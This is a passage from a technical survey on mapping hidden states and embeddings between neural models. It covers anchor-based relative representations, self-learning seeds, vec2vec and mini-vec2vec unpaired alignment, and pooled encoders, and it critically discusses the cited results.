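| Anchor "oven" | (0.6, 0.8) | (11, 10, −2) | 0.96 |

The raw entries for "bread" look unrelated, but its description is (0.80, 0.60, 0.96) in both models. A researcher can therefore look up a description from A among B's labelled words, or train a classifier on A's descriptions and apply it to B's. This works to the extent that angles match between the two models, which is the same assumption as the rotation hypothesis. Shifting a space also changes its cosines, so it's safer to subtract each model's mean before computing them.

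Relative representations don't escape the limits of a small anchor set. They too lose the part of x outside the anchors' span, and comparing descriptions is nearly the same as using a linear map. The dot product of x's description in A and a candidate c's description in B is

Σ cos(x, xᵢ) cos(c, yᵢ).

If all vectors have the same length, this score equals, up to a constant, the one that heavily penalised ridge regression gives to c. The earlier estimates of how many anchors are needed for naming therefore also apply here.

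An anchor that is nearly parallel to another adds little information. Suppose two states lie 40 degrees to either side of the first anchor, so their cosines with it are equal. A second anchor at right angles to the first separates them clearly, with cosines of 0.64 and −0.64. If the second anchor is only 5 degrees from the first, the cosines are 0.82 and 0.71, and a small disagreement between the models could hide the difference. A set of fifty animal names has a similar weakness, because the names differ mostly in the ways that animals do. Moschella and colleagues leave open how the choice of anchors affects what the descriptions can express.

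### Measuring similarity takes fewer anchors than fitting a map

Fifty anchors can give a good estimate of how similar two spaces are. They form 1,225 pairs of words, and each pair has one cosine in A and one in B. In the idealised model used earlier, where partners have cosine r after the best rotation, these two lists of cosines have a correlation of r². If r is 0.5, the correlation is 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.03, which places r between about 0.44 and 0.55. Rotating 50 anchors onto their partners cannot reveal r, as noted earlier, but comparing their mutual similarities can, because it fits nothing. (With real hidden states the estimate is rougher, since a few strong directions dominate the cosines.)

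The similarity score is a single number averaged over many pairs, whereas a map has millions of entries, and 50 anchors leave most of them undetermined.

*Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations* (Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference clearly. It describes about 20,000 English words in two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, and looks for each word's match in the other set. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the correct word's rank, so 1 is perfect.

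| Anchors | Mean cosine between a word's two descriptions | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 15 true pairs | 0.85 | 0.11–0.15 |
| 300 true pairs | 0.86 | 0.94–0.98 |

The cosine is almost the same with 15 anchors as with 300, but the map finds the right words only with 300. With 15, many wrong words must also have cosines above 0.85.

A low similarity score doesn't mean that a model lacks the information. *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues, 2026) used relative representations to compare networks that predict physical systems. Some networks, particularly transformers, forecast accurately despite low alignment with the others.

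### A shared space built from 300 prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, use relative representations to transfer directions to a model for which they have no labelled examples. Their anchors are 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 benchmarks. The method has four steps:

1. Run every model on the anchors, read the last token's state at one layer, subtract the model's mean and scale each state to length 1.
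2. In each source model, compute a direction for a property such as refusal, as the mean over 100 positive prompts minus the mean over 100 negative ones. Take its cosines with the 300 anchors.
3. Average these lists of 300 numbers over the source models.
4. In the new model, add up the anchors' states with the 300 numbers as weights.

With one source model, these steps multiply its direction by YᵀX, where the rows of X and Y are the rescaled anchor states. This is again the heavily penalised ridge map. The "anchor coordinate space" is therefore a convenient way to average several source models, but it gets no more information from the anchors than a linear map does.

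The experiments cover ten properties in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, with each model held out in turn as the unseen one. Excluding Gemma, classifiers trained on the source models' descriptions reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on the unseen model. They also correctly identified, 83% of the time, which of the ten properties a prompt came from. Steering results were less consistent. For Mistral, the table shows how much each measure changed between subtracting and adding the vector at the largest strength.

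| Property | Transferred vector | Mistral's own vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, original benchmark | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Emotion (anger minus joy) | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The transferred refusal vector had 71–98% of the effect of Mistral's own, but the vectors for sentiment and emotion had only about 45%. For mathematics and social bias, Mistral's own vectors didn't steer consistently either, so those properties can't test the map.

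Eighty of the 300 anchors are safety prompts, so refusal is not a held-out concept. Some of these prompts come from XSTest, which the paper treats as an out-of-distribution test. The anchor pool also draws on the benchmarks that define the mathematics, factual and toxicity directions. Kim and Han checked that no exact prompt appears in both sets, but the anchors still vary along these properties. Emotion has no benchmark in the pool, and it had the lowest AUROC of the ten concepts, 0.77.

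Other design choices also raise the detection scores. For several properties, the positive and negative prompts come from different benchmarks, such as one of toxic comments and one of news articles, so a classifier can score well by recognising the format rather than the property. The paper reports no scores for the target model's own classifiers, so the best achievable score is unknown. The researchers also chose the layer in each model whose labelled directions agreed best with those of the other models, although a uniform depth worked about as well for detection.

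The researchers also tested smaller anchor sets with Mistral as the target. With 75 anchors, the ten-way accuracy was 83.2% and the AUROC 0.952, compared with 84.3% and 0.959 for 600. In the isotropic model, going from 75 to 600 anchors would almost triple the margin between right and wrong candidates. We'd expect so small a difference in the results if a few strong directions separate these ten kinds of prompt and 75 anchors already cover them. The results don't show that 75 anchors are enough for finer concepts, or for steering, which the researchers tested only with 300. A stronger test would remove all the safety prompts from the anchor pool and then try to transfer refusal.

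Gemma fitted the shared space poorly. Directions for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 among the other four models, but only 0.19 between those models and Gemma. For factual questions, the cosine with Gemma was negative. Ten-way accuracy with Gemma as the target was 16%, where chance is 10%. One possible cause is that a few very strong directions in Gemma dominate its cosines with the anchors. Whitening would test this, but Kim and Han do not report trying it.

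### Learned anchors and whitened inner products

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the cosine with a similarity that accounts for how much each direction varies:

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ and Σ are the model's mean state and covariance. If B's states are an invertible affine function of A's, y = Mx + b, then B's covariance is MΣMᵀ, and the similarity in B is

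(x − μ)ᵀMᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ M(a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

M cancels, so the descriptions agree even if the spaces differ by stretching and shearing as well as rotation. In practice the covariance is pulled slightly towards equal variance, which makes the result more stable but the cancellation only approximate.

They also learn the anchors instead of drawing them at random. Each anchor is a weighted average of the states for a large set of support inputs, with the same weights in every model. Training favours weights that spread the anchors over the data and keep them nearly perpendicular. It can also favour weights that give the same input similar descriptions in different models. Averaging makes each anchor less noisy, because errors specific to single inputs partly cancel.

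The test on language models used GPT-2, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Gemma-3-1B, with 3,300 English sentences built from templates. A match was correct if a sentence's description in one model was closest to its own description in another. The weights were learned without the target model. Learned anchors with the new similarity found the right sentence 82–96% of the time, compared with 0.3–10% for random anchors with ordinary cosines. The lowest scores suggest that there were 300 candidates, in which case chance would be about 0.3%.

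This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The baseline appears to take cosines without subtracting the mean, whereas Kim and Han subtract it and get useful transfer from unlearned anchors. The sentences are also built from the same templates, so they don't test held-out concepts. Whitening alone doesn't reliably help. In an ablation on images, random anchors often gave lower classification accuracy with the whitened similarity than with cosines. Svendsen and colleagues suspect that some random anchors lie close to the mean and contribute mostly noise.

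The method also does not reduce the number of pairs a researcher needs. The descriptions have 300 entries, but each anchor mixes many inputs, and every new model must process the whole support set. For images, accuracy levelled off at about 5,000 to 10,000 support inputs. The learned anchors summarize thousands of pairs well, so their success is little evidence of what a few dozen pairs could do.

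### The vocabulary as a source of anchors

Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so their vocabularies contain the same tokens. Each model has an output vector, or *unembedding*, for every token, and a token's vectors in two of these models form a pair. A researcher can read these pairs from the weights without running either model or labelling anything.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, first checked whether pairs of models have similar geometry. They computed the cosine similarities among the embeddings of 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated them between models. The correlations were high for most pairs within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families and low within Gemma 2. Some of the larger Llama models use separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, and only their prediction vectors had geometry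 similar to that of the other models.

The researchers then fitted a least-squares map on the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens and applied it to steering vectors from hidden layers. When Llama-3.2-1B is the source, this gives almost 49 pairs for each of its 2,048 dimensions, so missing directions are no longer the problem. They mapped vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from the 1B and 3B models to the 8B model. In most cases the behaviour changed much as it did with the 8B model's own vector. The mapped vectors also kept some recognisable content. A vector for preferring immediate rewards, mapped from the 8B model to the 3B one, had "simpler" and "immediate" among its nearest tokens. The results are mostly presented as curves, though, and there is no random vector for comparison.

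Lee and colleagues fit their map on unembeddings but apply it to steering vectors, which is a mistake under the first section's rules. An unembedding is a probe because it scores hidden states, whereas a steering vector is a displacement. Suppose that both models give every token the same score, uᴮ·h_B = uᴬ·h_A. If we regress A's unembeddings on B's, so that uᴬ ≈ Nuᴮ, the scores match when h_B = Nᵀh_A. We should therefore map the steering vector with Nᵀ. In the first section's two-dimensional example, Lee and colleagues' rule would leave the displacement (1, 0) unchanged when it should become (1, 2).

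The two rules agree for a rotation, up to a change of scale. The vectors may therefore have worked because these closely related models differ by little more than a rotation, or just because steering tolerates a fairly inaccurate direction. Comparing the two rules would take almost no extra computation.

Vocabulary anchors also provide little information about the middle layers, because unembeddings act on the final hidden state. Lee and colleagues argue that a direction added earlier can persist to the end, because each block adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. But middle layers may also hold information that later blocks use without making a particular token more likely. Murphy and Brostow's results suggest that this matters, since their ridge map fitted only on output vectors did clearly worse than one fitted on vectors from the middle layer.

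Many concepts have no token of their own. "Prisoner's dilemma" takes several, "bank" has one vector for both its meanings, and sarcasm exists only in context. Some tokens also make poor anchors. Lee and colleagues found tokens whose local neighbourhoods had nothing in common between models, perhaps because the tokens rarely occurred in training. In GPT-2 medium, the neighbours of "police" include "cops" and "NYPD", while those of the fragment "oit" have no common meaning. Whole words are therefore probably better anchors, although Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

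A simple way to avoid most of these problems is to use the shared words as *inputs* in a fixed prompt, as in Lindsey's method. This works with different tokenizers and with concepts of several words, and it yields thousands of anchors without labels. Researchers who can run both models freely are therefore rarely limited to a few dozen anchors. The limit matters when they have a model's stored vectors but cannot run the model on new text.

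### Growing a seed by matching neighbours

In that situation, *self-learning* can expand a small set of known pairs, called the seed. It needs a large collection of vectors from each model, most of them without known partners.

1. Fit a rotation on the seed.
2. Map every source vector into the target's space and match it to its nearest neighbour there.
3. Keep only mutual matches, where each vector is the other's nearest neighbour.
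4. Refit the rotation on these matches and return to step 2, until the average similarity of the matches stops rising.

The optional third step limits the effect of *hubs*, target vectors that are the nearest neighbour of many unrelated words, by matching each hub with at most one word.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2017), in *Learning bilingual word embeddings with (almost) no bilingual data*, used the loop without the mutual filter to translate English words into Italian, German and Finnish. They used 300-dimensional embeddings of 200,000 words in each language and measured top-1 retrieval on 1,500 test words.

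| Seed | Method | Italian | German | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pairs | One fit | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.21% |
| 25 pairs | Self-learning | 37.3% | 39.6% | 28.2% |
| 5,000 pairs | One fit | 39.3% | 41.9% | 30.6% |
| 5,000 pairs | Self-learning | 39.7% | 40.9% | 28.7% |

Self-learning made 25 pairs almost as good as 5,000. Five different seed sets of 25 pairs averaged 38.2% for Italian, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. Pairing numerals such as "1992" with themselves removed the need for a dictionary and gave 39.4% for Italian.

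Surprisingly, the loop can start from a map that gets only about one test word in a thousand right. Artetxe and colleagues explain this by the loop's objective, which doesn't include the seed. The loop maximises the total similarity between each mapped word and its nearest target word, and neither rematching nor refitting can lower this total. A rotation that aligns the two languages scores well because it puts most words near their translations. The seed only supplies a starting point from which the loop can reach such a rotation.

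Exact matches alone probably can't account for the improvement in the first rounds. If a share p of N matches is correct and the rest are pure noise, the idealised model gives a margin of p·r²√N, compared with r²√n for n true pairs. The matches improve on the seed only if p is above √(n/N), which is 1.1% for 25 pairs and 200,000 words. The first map's accuracy on the test words was well below that, so near misses must have helped. The final errors included "Volvo" matched to "BMW", which is wrong as a translation but still maps one car brand to another.

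### How a bad seed locks in wrong matches

The loop matches each word to one close to where the current map sends it, so refitting on wrong matches can reinforce the map that produced them. Suppose both models place four words at the same angles on a circle, so the correct map involves no rotation. If the seed's only pair wrongly matches "bread" in A with "joy" in B, on the opposite side of the circle, the fitted map is a half-turn.

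| Word in A | Angle | After the half-turn | Nearest word in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bread" | 0° | 180° | "joy" (180°) |
| "river" | 80° | 260° | "chair" (280°) |
| "joy" | 180° | 0° | "bread" (0°) |
| "chair" | 280° | 100° | "river" (80°) |

All four matches are wrong but mutual, so the filter removes none of them. The best rotation for these matches is again a half-turn, because the 20-degree errors for "river" and "chair" cancel. The loop stops there with an average cosine of 0.97. No single step leads from there to the correct map, which would score 1.

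A large vocabulary is rarely this symmetrical, but the same thing happens in practice. When Artetxe and colleagues started from a random map, the objective rose with each round and then stopped at a solution with 0% accuracy. A rising objective is therefore no evidence that the matches are right. Its final value is more informative, since runs that ended higher were also more accurate. A researcher can start from several seeds, keep the run with the highest final value and check it on true pairs that the loop never used. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) later replaced the seed with a starting point computed from the embeddings alone.

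Hidden states of language models would be a harder case because 25 pairs can span about 8% of 300 dimensions but only 0.6% of 4,096. Spanning 8% of 4,096 dimensions would take about 340 pairs. The argument for the objective also assumes far more words than dimensions, so the unlabelled collections would need tens of thousands of entries.

### Bootstrapped anchors

Cannistraci and colleagues apply the same idea to relative representations. They start with 15 known pairs and choose 285 more anchors in one space, whose partners in the other space are unknown. They use random vectors as stand-ins for the missing partners, then describe all the words in both spaces relative to the anchors. The Sinkhorn algorithm computes a soft one-to-one matching between the two sets of descriptions, and the method adjusts the 285 vectors to make matched descriptions more alike. After 250 rounds, it replaces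 each of these vectors with the nearest real word.

On the FastText and Word2Vec data, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.11–0.15 with the 15 seeds to 0.99, slightly above the 0.94–0.98 for 300 true pairs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which retells this work, concludes that pairs of identical words are not the best anchors for retrieval. A simpler explanation is that the method tunes its anchors so that descriptions of these 20,000 words agree across the two spaces, and retrieval is then tested on the same words. The tuning doesn't use the true pairings, but the 300 true anchors were not tuned this way. A fair comparison would test both on words not used in the matching.

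The method did less well on images. For two vision transformers and CIFAR-10 images, bootstrapping raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.03–0.04 to 0.23–0.28, at best matching the result for 300 true anchors. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* leaves open which spaces allow bootstrapping.

The closest test to one on the hidden states of a generative language model uses RoBERTa, which represents text but isn't designed to generate it. Cannistraci and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from the representations of one language's model, then applied it to those of the other language's model.

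| Classifier and model | 15 seeds | Bootstrapped to 300 | 300 true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English classifier, Spanish model | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Spanish classifier, English model | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Bootstrapping recovered a little over half of the gap between the scores for 15 and 300 true pairs, without extra supervision. However, predicting one of five star ratings depends on far fewer directions than telling thousands of concepts apart. Neither this study nor the 2017 translation experiments test whether a grown set of anchors can identify held-out concepts in the middle layers of a generative model.

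## Aligning spaces without any paired examples

Unpaired alignment needs no known pairs, whereas every method so far has needed at least a few. The researcher starts with one collection of vectors from A and another from B, usually made from different texts, and tries to recover the map from the shapes of the two collections. This works very well between text embedding models and less reliably between image models and text models. Researchers don't yet know whether it works between the hidden states of two generative language models.

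### Finding the map and the matching together

If the researcher knew which vectors correspond, the Procrustes formula would give the map. If they knew the map, they could apply it and match each mapped vector to one nearby. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, write the joint problem as minimising

Σ Tᵢⱼ ‖Wxᵢ − yⱼ‖²

over both W and T, where W is a rotation and Tᵢⱼ is the share of xᵢ that the matching assigns to yⱼ. Solving for W and T in turn never raises this total, but like self-learning from a bad seed, it can settle on wrong matches. A good starting guess is therefore essential.

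Distances within each collection can provide one, because a rotation doesn't change them. Suppose that in A, "bread" is at (0, 0), "river" is at (3, 0) and "joy" is at (0, 4), and that B has three unlabelled vectors, p = (1, 1), q = (5, 4) and s = (5, 1).

| Pair in A | Distance | Pair in B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bread" and "river" | 3 | s and q | 3 |
| "bread" and "joy" | 4 | s and p | 4 |
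| "river" and "joy" | 5 | q and p | 5 |

The two shorter distances in A both involve "bread", and the two shorter distances in B both involve s, so s must be "bread". That makes q "river" and p "joy", and the map is a quarter-turn plus a shift.

This method fails when the words are arranged symmetrically. If "joy" were at (0, 3), it would be as far from "bread" as "river" is, and a map that swapped "joy" and "river" would fit perfectly. Near-symmetry is almost as bad, because if the two distances are 3.0 and 3.1 in A, a small disagreement between the models can reverse their order in B and make the wrong matching fit better. Using more words makes exact symmetry unlikely, but it also makes the search harder, because the number of possible matchings grows from 6 for three words to about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for 50.

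The variances alone can't identify the map. We could match A's strongest direction of variation to B's strongest, the second to the second, and so on, but each direction could still point either way. For vectors with 768 entries, that leaves 2⁷⁶⁸ candidate maps. If the vectors followed a normal distribution, nothing else in the data could distinguish them. Whitening helps when pairs are known, but here it removes the differences in variance that we need to match the directions. Unpaired alignment therefore depends on other irregularities in the data, such as clusters of different sizes at uneven distances.

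The two collections must also share these irregularities. If A's vectors come from medical records and B's from film reviews, the best matching may pair diseases with genres. If the models arrange the same texts differently, even the best rotation will align them poorly, and a wrong one may score higher.

### From word translation to optimal transport

The problem first attracted attention in word translation. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau et al., 2018) aligned the word embeddings of two languages by adversarial training. A discriminator network learns to distinguish mapped source vectors from real target vectors, while the map learns to make the two indistinguishable. When the discriminator can no longer separate them, the mapped vectors have the same distribution as the target vectors, but individual words may still be in the wrong places.

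Søgaard et al. (2018) found that this approach did much worse for some morphologically rich languages, and when the two sets of embeddings were trained on text from different domains or with different algorithms. The drop with different algorithms is a bad sign for decoding across models, since two language models differ in more than their training text. Using words spelled identically in both languages as a weak signal made the method more robust.

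*Optimal transport* replaces the discriminator with an explicit matching. It treats each collection as a pile of mass and looks for a plan T that moves one pile onto the other. The ordinary version minimizes the total distance between mapped source vectors and their matched target vectors, weighted by the mass moved, so it needs a map first. The joint problem above, which finds the map and the plan together, is called *Wasserstein Procrustes*. *Gromov–Wasserstein* transport instead looks for a plan that preserves the distances within each collection, as we did with the three words, so it can start without a map and compare spaces of different widths.

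Even et al. (2024) prove recovery results for when one collection of vectors is a rotated, shuffled and noisy copy of the other. Collections made from different texts have no such one-to-one matching, so the evidence on how many vectors are needed to align them comes from experiments rather than theory.

### How vec2vec works

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied adversarial alignment to embeddings of whole texts. They were motivated by security. An attacker who steals a database of embeddings but can't run the model that made them might translate them into the space of a known model and learn what the documents were about.

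Their method, vec2vec, has three kinds of component, all of them small neural networks:

- An *input adapter* for each model carries its vectors into a shared space.
- One *shared translator* processes vectors in that space, whichever model they came from.
- An *output adapter* for each model carries the result back into that model's own space.

To translate a vector x from A to B, vec2vec applies A's input adapter, the shared translator and B's output adapter. We call this function F and the reverse translation G. Using A's adapters at both ends should return x. Training combines several losses, each of which alone would allow many wrong maps.

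| Loss term | What it penalises | Wrong maps it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, in each model's space | Translated vectors that a discriminator can tell from real ones | Any map that reproduces the overall distribution |
| Adversarial, in the shared space | Vectors that a discriminator can trace to A or B | Any mismatch that leaves the two distributions alike |
| Reconstruction | The difference between x and its reconstruction through A's own adapters | Any map between the models, since it involves only one |
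| Cycle consistency | The difference between x and G(F(x)) | Swapping "bread" with "joy" on the way out and back again on the return |
| Vector space preservation | Changes in the dot products between vectors | Any rotation |

The last term pushes F towards a rotation, and the adversarial terms push it towards a map whose outputs match B's distribution. If the collections are irregular enough, few maps meet both conditions.

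The paper's formula for vector space preservation appears to contain a mistake. It compares the dot product of two texts in one collection with the dot product of two different texts in the other. Because the collections are unpaired, this would reward a translator for making all dot products equal to their average. The intended formula is presumably (xᵢ·xⱼ − F(xᵢ)·F(xⱼ))², which compares the same two texts before and after translation.

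### What vec2vec achieved

The main experiments used five text embedding models with 768 entries per vector. GTE, E5 and Stella are built on BERT, GTR on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa. For each pair of models, the researchers trained on two disjoint sets of a million 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They tested top-1 retrieval on new passages in batches of 8,192, where chance accuracy is about 0.01%.

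The simplest baseline leaves the vectors unchanged. It gets nearly everything right when both models are built on BERT, presumably because fine-tuning left their coordinates close to BERT's. Six of the twenty directed pairs are between such models, so they are a poor test of translation. The baseline scores 0% on the other fourteen.

| Test texts | Candidates | vec2vec, different backbones | vec2vec, both BERT | No map, both BERT |
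|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Natural Questions passages | 8,192 | 82–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

In the first row, vec2vec matched most passages to the right vector among thousands without using any known pairs, even across models with different backbones.

The second baseline, optimal transport, had the advantage that both collections contained the same texts. Even the best of several algorithms retrieved 0% of the passages between models with different backbones. But its average cosine with the correct vectors was 0.67–0.85, close to vec2vec's 0.74–0.87. From GTR to E5, both methods had a cosine of 0.83, although vec2vec found the right passage 84% of the time. A transport plan without clear matches spreads its mass over many vectors, so it predicts something close to the mean embedding,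 which has a high cosine with every vector in these spaces. A high cosine without centring is therefore very weak evidence of a correct match.

Retrieval accuracy dropped sharply on medical records, which are much further than tweets from the encyclopaedic text used for training. From GTE to E5, vec2vec found the right record 54% of the time, compared with 98% when the vectors were left unchanged, so the learned map damaged a correspondence that already existed.

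The medical data also provide the closest thing to a test of naming held-out concepts. The researchers compared each translated record with 2,673 disease descriptions in the target space and counted a success if any of the ten closest descriptions applied to the record. Between models with different backbones, the success rate was 9–36%, against 3–20% with untranslated vectors and 76–100% when the same model embedded both records and descriptions. The paper takes the survival of concepts such as "alveolar periostitis", which never occurs in the training text, as evidence of a universal representation. The scores show some transfer of unseen concepts, but translation loses most of the disease information available in the target model's own vectors.

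On tweet topics, translated vectors did about as well as native ones, though the native ones gave the right topic only 24–34% of the time.

vec2vec also connected GTE to a Qwen3 embedding model with four billion parameters and 2,560 entries per vector, with 88–92% top-1 retrieval from 1,024 candidates. That single pair took 20 days on an A100 GPU. With CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, results ranged from 0% to 72%.

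### Data requirements and failed runs

To see how much data vec2vec needs, the researchers kept a million GTR vectors and reduced the number of GTE vectors.

| GTE vectors | Top-1 retrieval, GTE to GTR | Mean rank of the correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 81% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 85% | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 92% | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 2.7 |

The method goes from almost useless to good somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 vectors. This test doesn't show what happens when both collections are small, which interpretability researchers are more likely to face.

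Training often fails. In a test with 15 random starts and ten passes over the data, only 3 runs reached 80% accuracy for models with different backbones, compared with 14 for models with the same backbone. Jha and colleagues therefore trained several times and kept the best run. Choosing that run by retrieval accuracy would require true pairs, so a researcher without pairs needs another way to identify a good run.

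The instability also weakens the evidence that every loss term is necessary. Removing vector space preservation, cycle consistency or the adversarial loss in the shared space reduced GTE-to-GTR retrieval from 91% to 0%. But if most runs between different backbones fail even with every loss term, a single failure after removing one may be due to an unlucky random start. Repeating each ablation with many random starts would settle this.

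### The linear alternative

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, removed the adversarial training and fitted a nearly orthogonal matrix instead. The procedure subtracts each collection's mean, scales every vector to length 1 and then does the following:

1. Split each collection into 20 clusters, and match the clusters' centres so that their similarities to one another agree as well as possible.
2. Repeat this 30 times with different random clusters, which gives 600 matched centres, some of them wrong.
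3. Describe every vector by its cosines with the centres. Pair each source vector with the average of the 50 target vectors whose descriptions are most similar.
4. Fit a Procrustes map on these artificial pairs.
5. Map a sample of 10,000 source vectors, pair each with the average of its 50 nearest target vectors and refit. Repeat up to 100 times, averaging each new map with the old one.
6. Make one final correction by matching 500 clusters.

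The first step applies the method of the three-word example on a larger scale, with clusters in place of words. Clusters are more stable than single texts because two different sets of passages will both contain groups about sport or medicine, even if they share no passages. Step 3 uses the matched centres as the anchors of a relative representation. Step 5 resembles the self-learning loop, but it averages many neighbours because no source vector has a true partner in the other collection.

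Such crude pairs can be good enough because independent errors tend to average out over many pairs. In the idealised model from earlier, suppose that each artificial partner has a cosine of only 0.1 with the correctly rotated source vector. With 25,904 pairs, 768 dimensions and r = 0.5, a heavily penalised map would still score the correct candidate about 7 standard deviations above a typical wrong one. The largest of 8,192 random scores is only about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, so retrieval would be almost perfect. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Matching the sport cluster to the medicine cluster moves thousands of vectors in the same wrong direction, which averaging can't fix. That is probably why repeating the cluster matching reduces failures.

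| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for training | 1,000,000 per model | 25,904 per model |
| Time for one pair | 1–7 days on a GPU | Under 10 minutes on a CPU |
| Top-1 retrieval, 8,192 candidates | 82–100% | 96–100% |
| Mean rank of the correct passage | 1.0–5.9 | 1.0–1.1 |

The retrieval figures cover the same twenty directed pairs and the same dataset, although the evaluation sets differ slightly. Dar ran each pair three times and got almost identical results, except for GTR and GTE, where the procedure often settled on a worse solution until he increased the number of clusters from 20 to 30. Even those worse solutions had about 90% top-1 retrieval, but a researcher without true pairs wouldn't have seen that anything was wrong.

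The success of an almost orthogonal map suggests that these embedding spaces differ by little more than a rotation. As noted earlier, contrastive training favours such similarity, but ordinary language-model training does not, so hidden states may be harder to align.

### Collections of encoders

Aligning an image model with a text model is harder because their spaces have less in common. Schnaus and colleagues improved on mini-vec2vec with GeoWarP, which uses a stronger solver to match the clusters, then alternates between matching batches of 10,000 vectors one to one and refitting the rotation. They measured error as the share of candidates ranked above the correct one, which is 0 for perfect retrieval and 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over 21 pairs of vision and language models, this error was 0.154 for GeoWarP and 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, so the unpaired maps found roughly the right region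 of the space but not the right caption. The error for CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, was 0.0006.

In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) then measured how often such fits fail. They tested all 21 pairings of seven vision encoders with three text encoders on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, using five random seeds per pair. The texts used for fitting included no captions of the images used for fitting. They counted a fit as failed if its error was above 0.05.

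| Method | Mean error | Failed fits out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 |
| GeoWarP, one pair at a time | 0.146 | 68 |
| Pooled encoders | 0.010 | 0 |
| Rotation fitted on 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 |

(vec2vec had about 41,000 vectors per side here, far fewer than the million in its original experiments, so its result is partly a matter of data.)

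Their own method, in the fourth row, uses exact pairs within each group of encoders, which are available because all the vision encoders can process the same images and all the text encoders the same texts. The researchers join the vectors that the seven vision encoders give to each image and reduce them to 768 principal components, which form a vision pool. They build a text pool the same way, then fit one rotation between the two pools without using any pairs. They also fit a Procrustes map from each encoder into its own pool, using the known pairs. Chaining two of these maps with the rotation connects any vision encoder to any text encoder.

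Pooling seems to help by averaging out the peculiarities of single models. The pooled spaces scored 0.73 on CKA, the similarity score introduced earlier, while individual pairs scored 0.48–0.68. Pooling also made the search less dependent on luck. With a single attempt at matching the clusters, 3 of 105 pooled fits failed, compared with 58 of 63 ordinary ones. Adding more encoders didn't always help, though. Two vision encoders that matched poorly with all the others made larger pools collapse until the researchers gave those two less weight.

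Even the pooled result is coarse. With 40,504 captions to choose from, an error of 0.01 means that about 400 wrong captions rank above the right one on average. That may be enough to tell "bread" from "furniture", but probably not "bread" from "cake".

Results between two languages were much more precise. Yin and colleagues pooled five English and five Chinese sentence encoders and fitted the rotation on disjoint halves of 30,000 sentences from TED talks. In one run, the pooled maps found the right Chinese sentence 89.5% of the time, close to the 92.9% for maps fitted on true pairs.

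Pooling didn't fix the failures caused by smaller or more specialised datasets. On two sets of detailed image captions, with 8,000 to 20,000 images before splitting, new pooled fits had errors of about 0.31 and 0.36. When the researchers reused the rotation already fitted on COCO, the errors were only about 0.015, so the spaces did share structure and the new fits had failed to find the right rotation.

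Results were worse for radiology images and their captions. Rotations fitted on true pairs reached an error of 0.15, but the pooled fit stayed at 0.51, which is chance. The unpaired objective gave the wrong maps a better score than the maps fitted on true pairs. More computing time can't fix this, because a better search would still select the wrong maps. The same happened with molecules and their descriptions.

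To detect wrong maps without true pairs, Yin and colleagues propose checking whether a map's matches agree with those of maps between other encoders. On 161 maps for COCO, this agreement separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.873 for the objective. However, a cutoff chosen on COCO rejected 13 of 20 successful maps on another collection of captions.

### Adding a few known pairs

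The same methods can combine a large unpaired collection with a few anchors. GeoWarP uses known pairs both to match clusters and to refit the rotation each time, and gives them the same total weight as all the inferred pairs. Schnaus and colleagues report that this approach clearly outperforms earlier methods when there are at most 100 known pairs.

With pooled encoders, ten known pairs reduced the mean error from 0.0099 to 0.0058, and its standard deviation across seeds from 0.0040 to 0.0002. A hundred pairs reduced the mean error only to 0.0056. The first few pairs apparently determine which of several plausible rotations is correct, and the unpaired data supply most of the detail.

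For one pair of encoders, the pooled fit without any known pairs was as good as an ordinary rotation fitted on 200 to 500 true pairs. Fitting on unpaired data therefore offers a way around the limit of a few dozen anchors, and those anchors may be enough to choose among the maps that the unpaired data allow. Testing this on language models would require only text that both models can process, split so that each model is given a different half.

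### From text embeddings to hidden states

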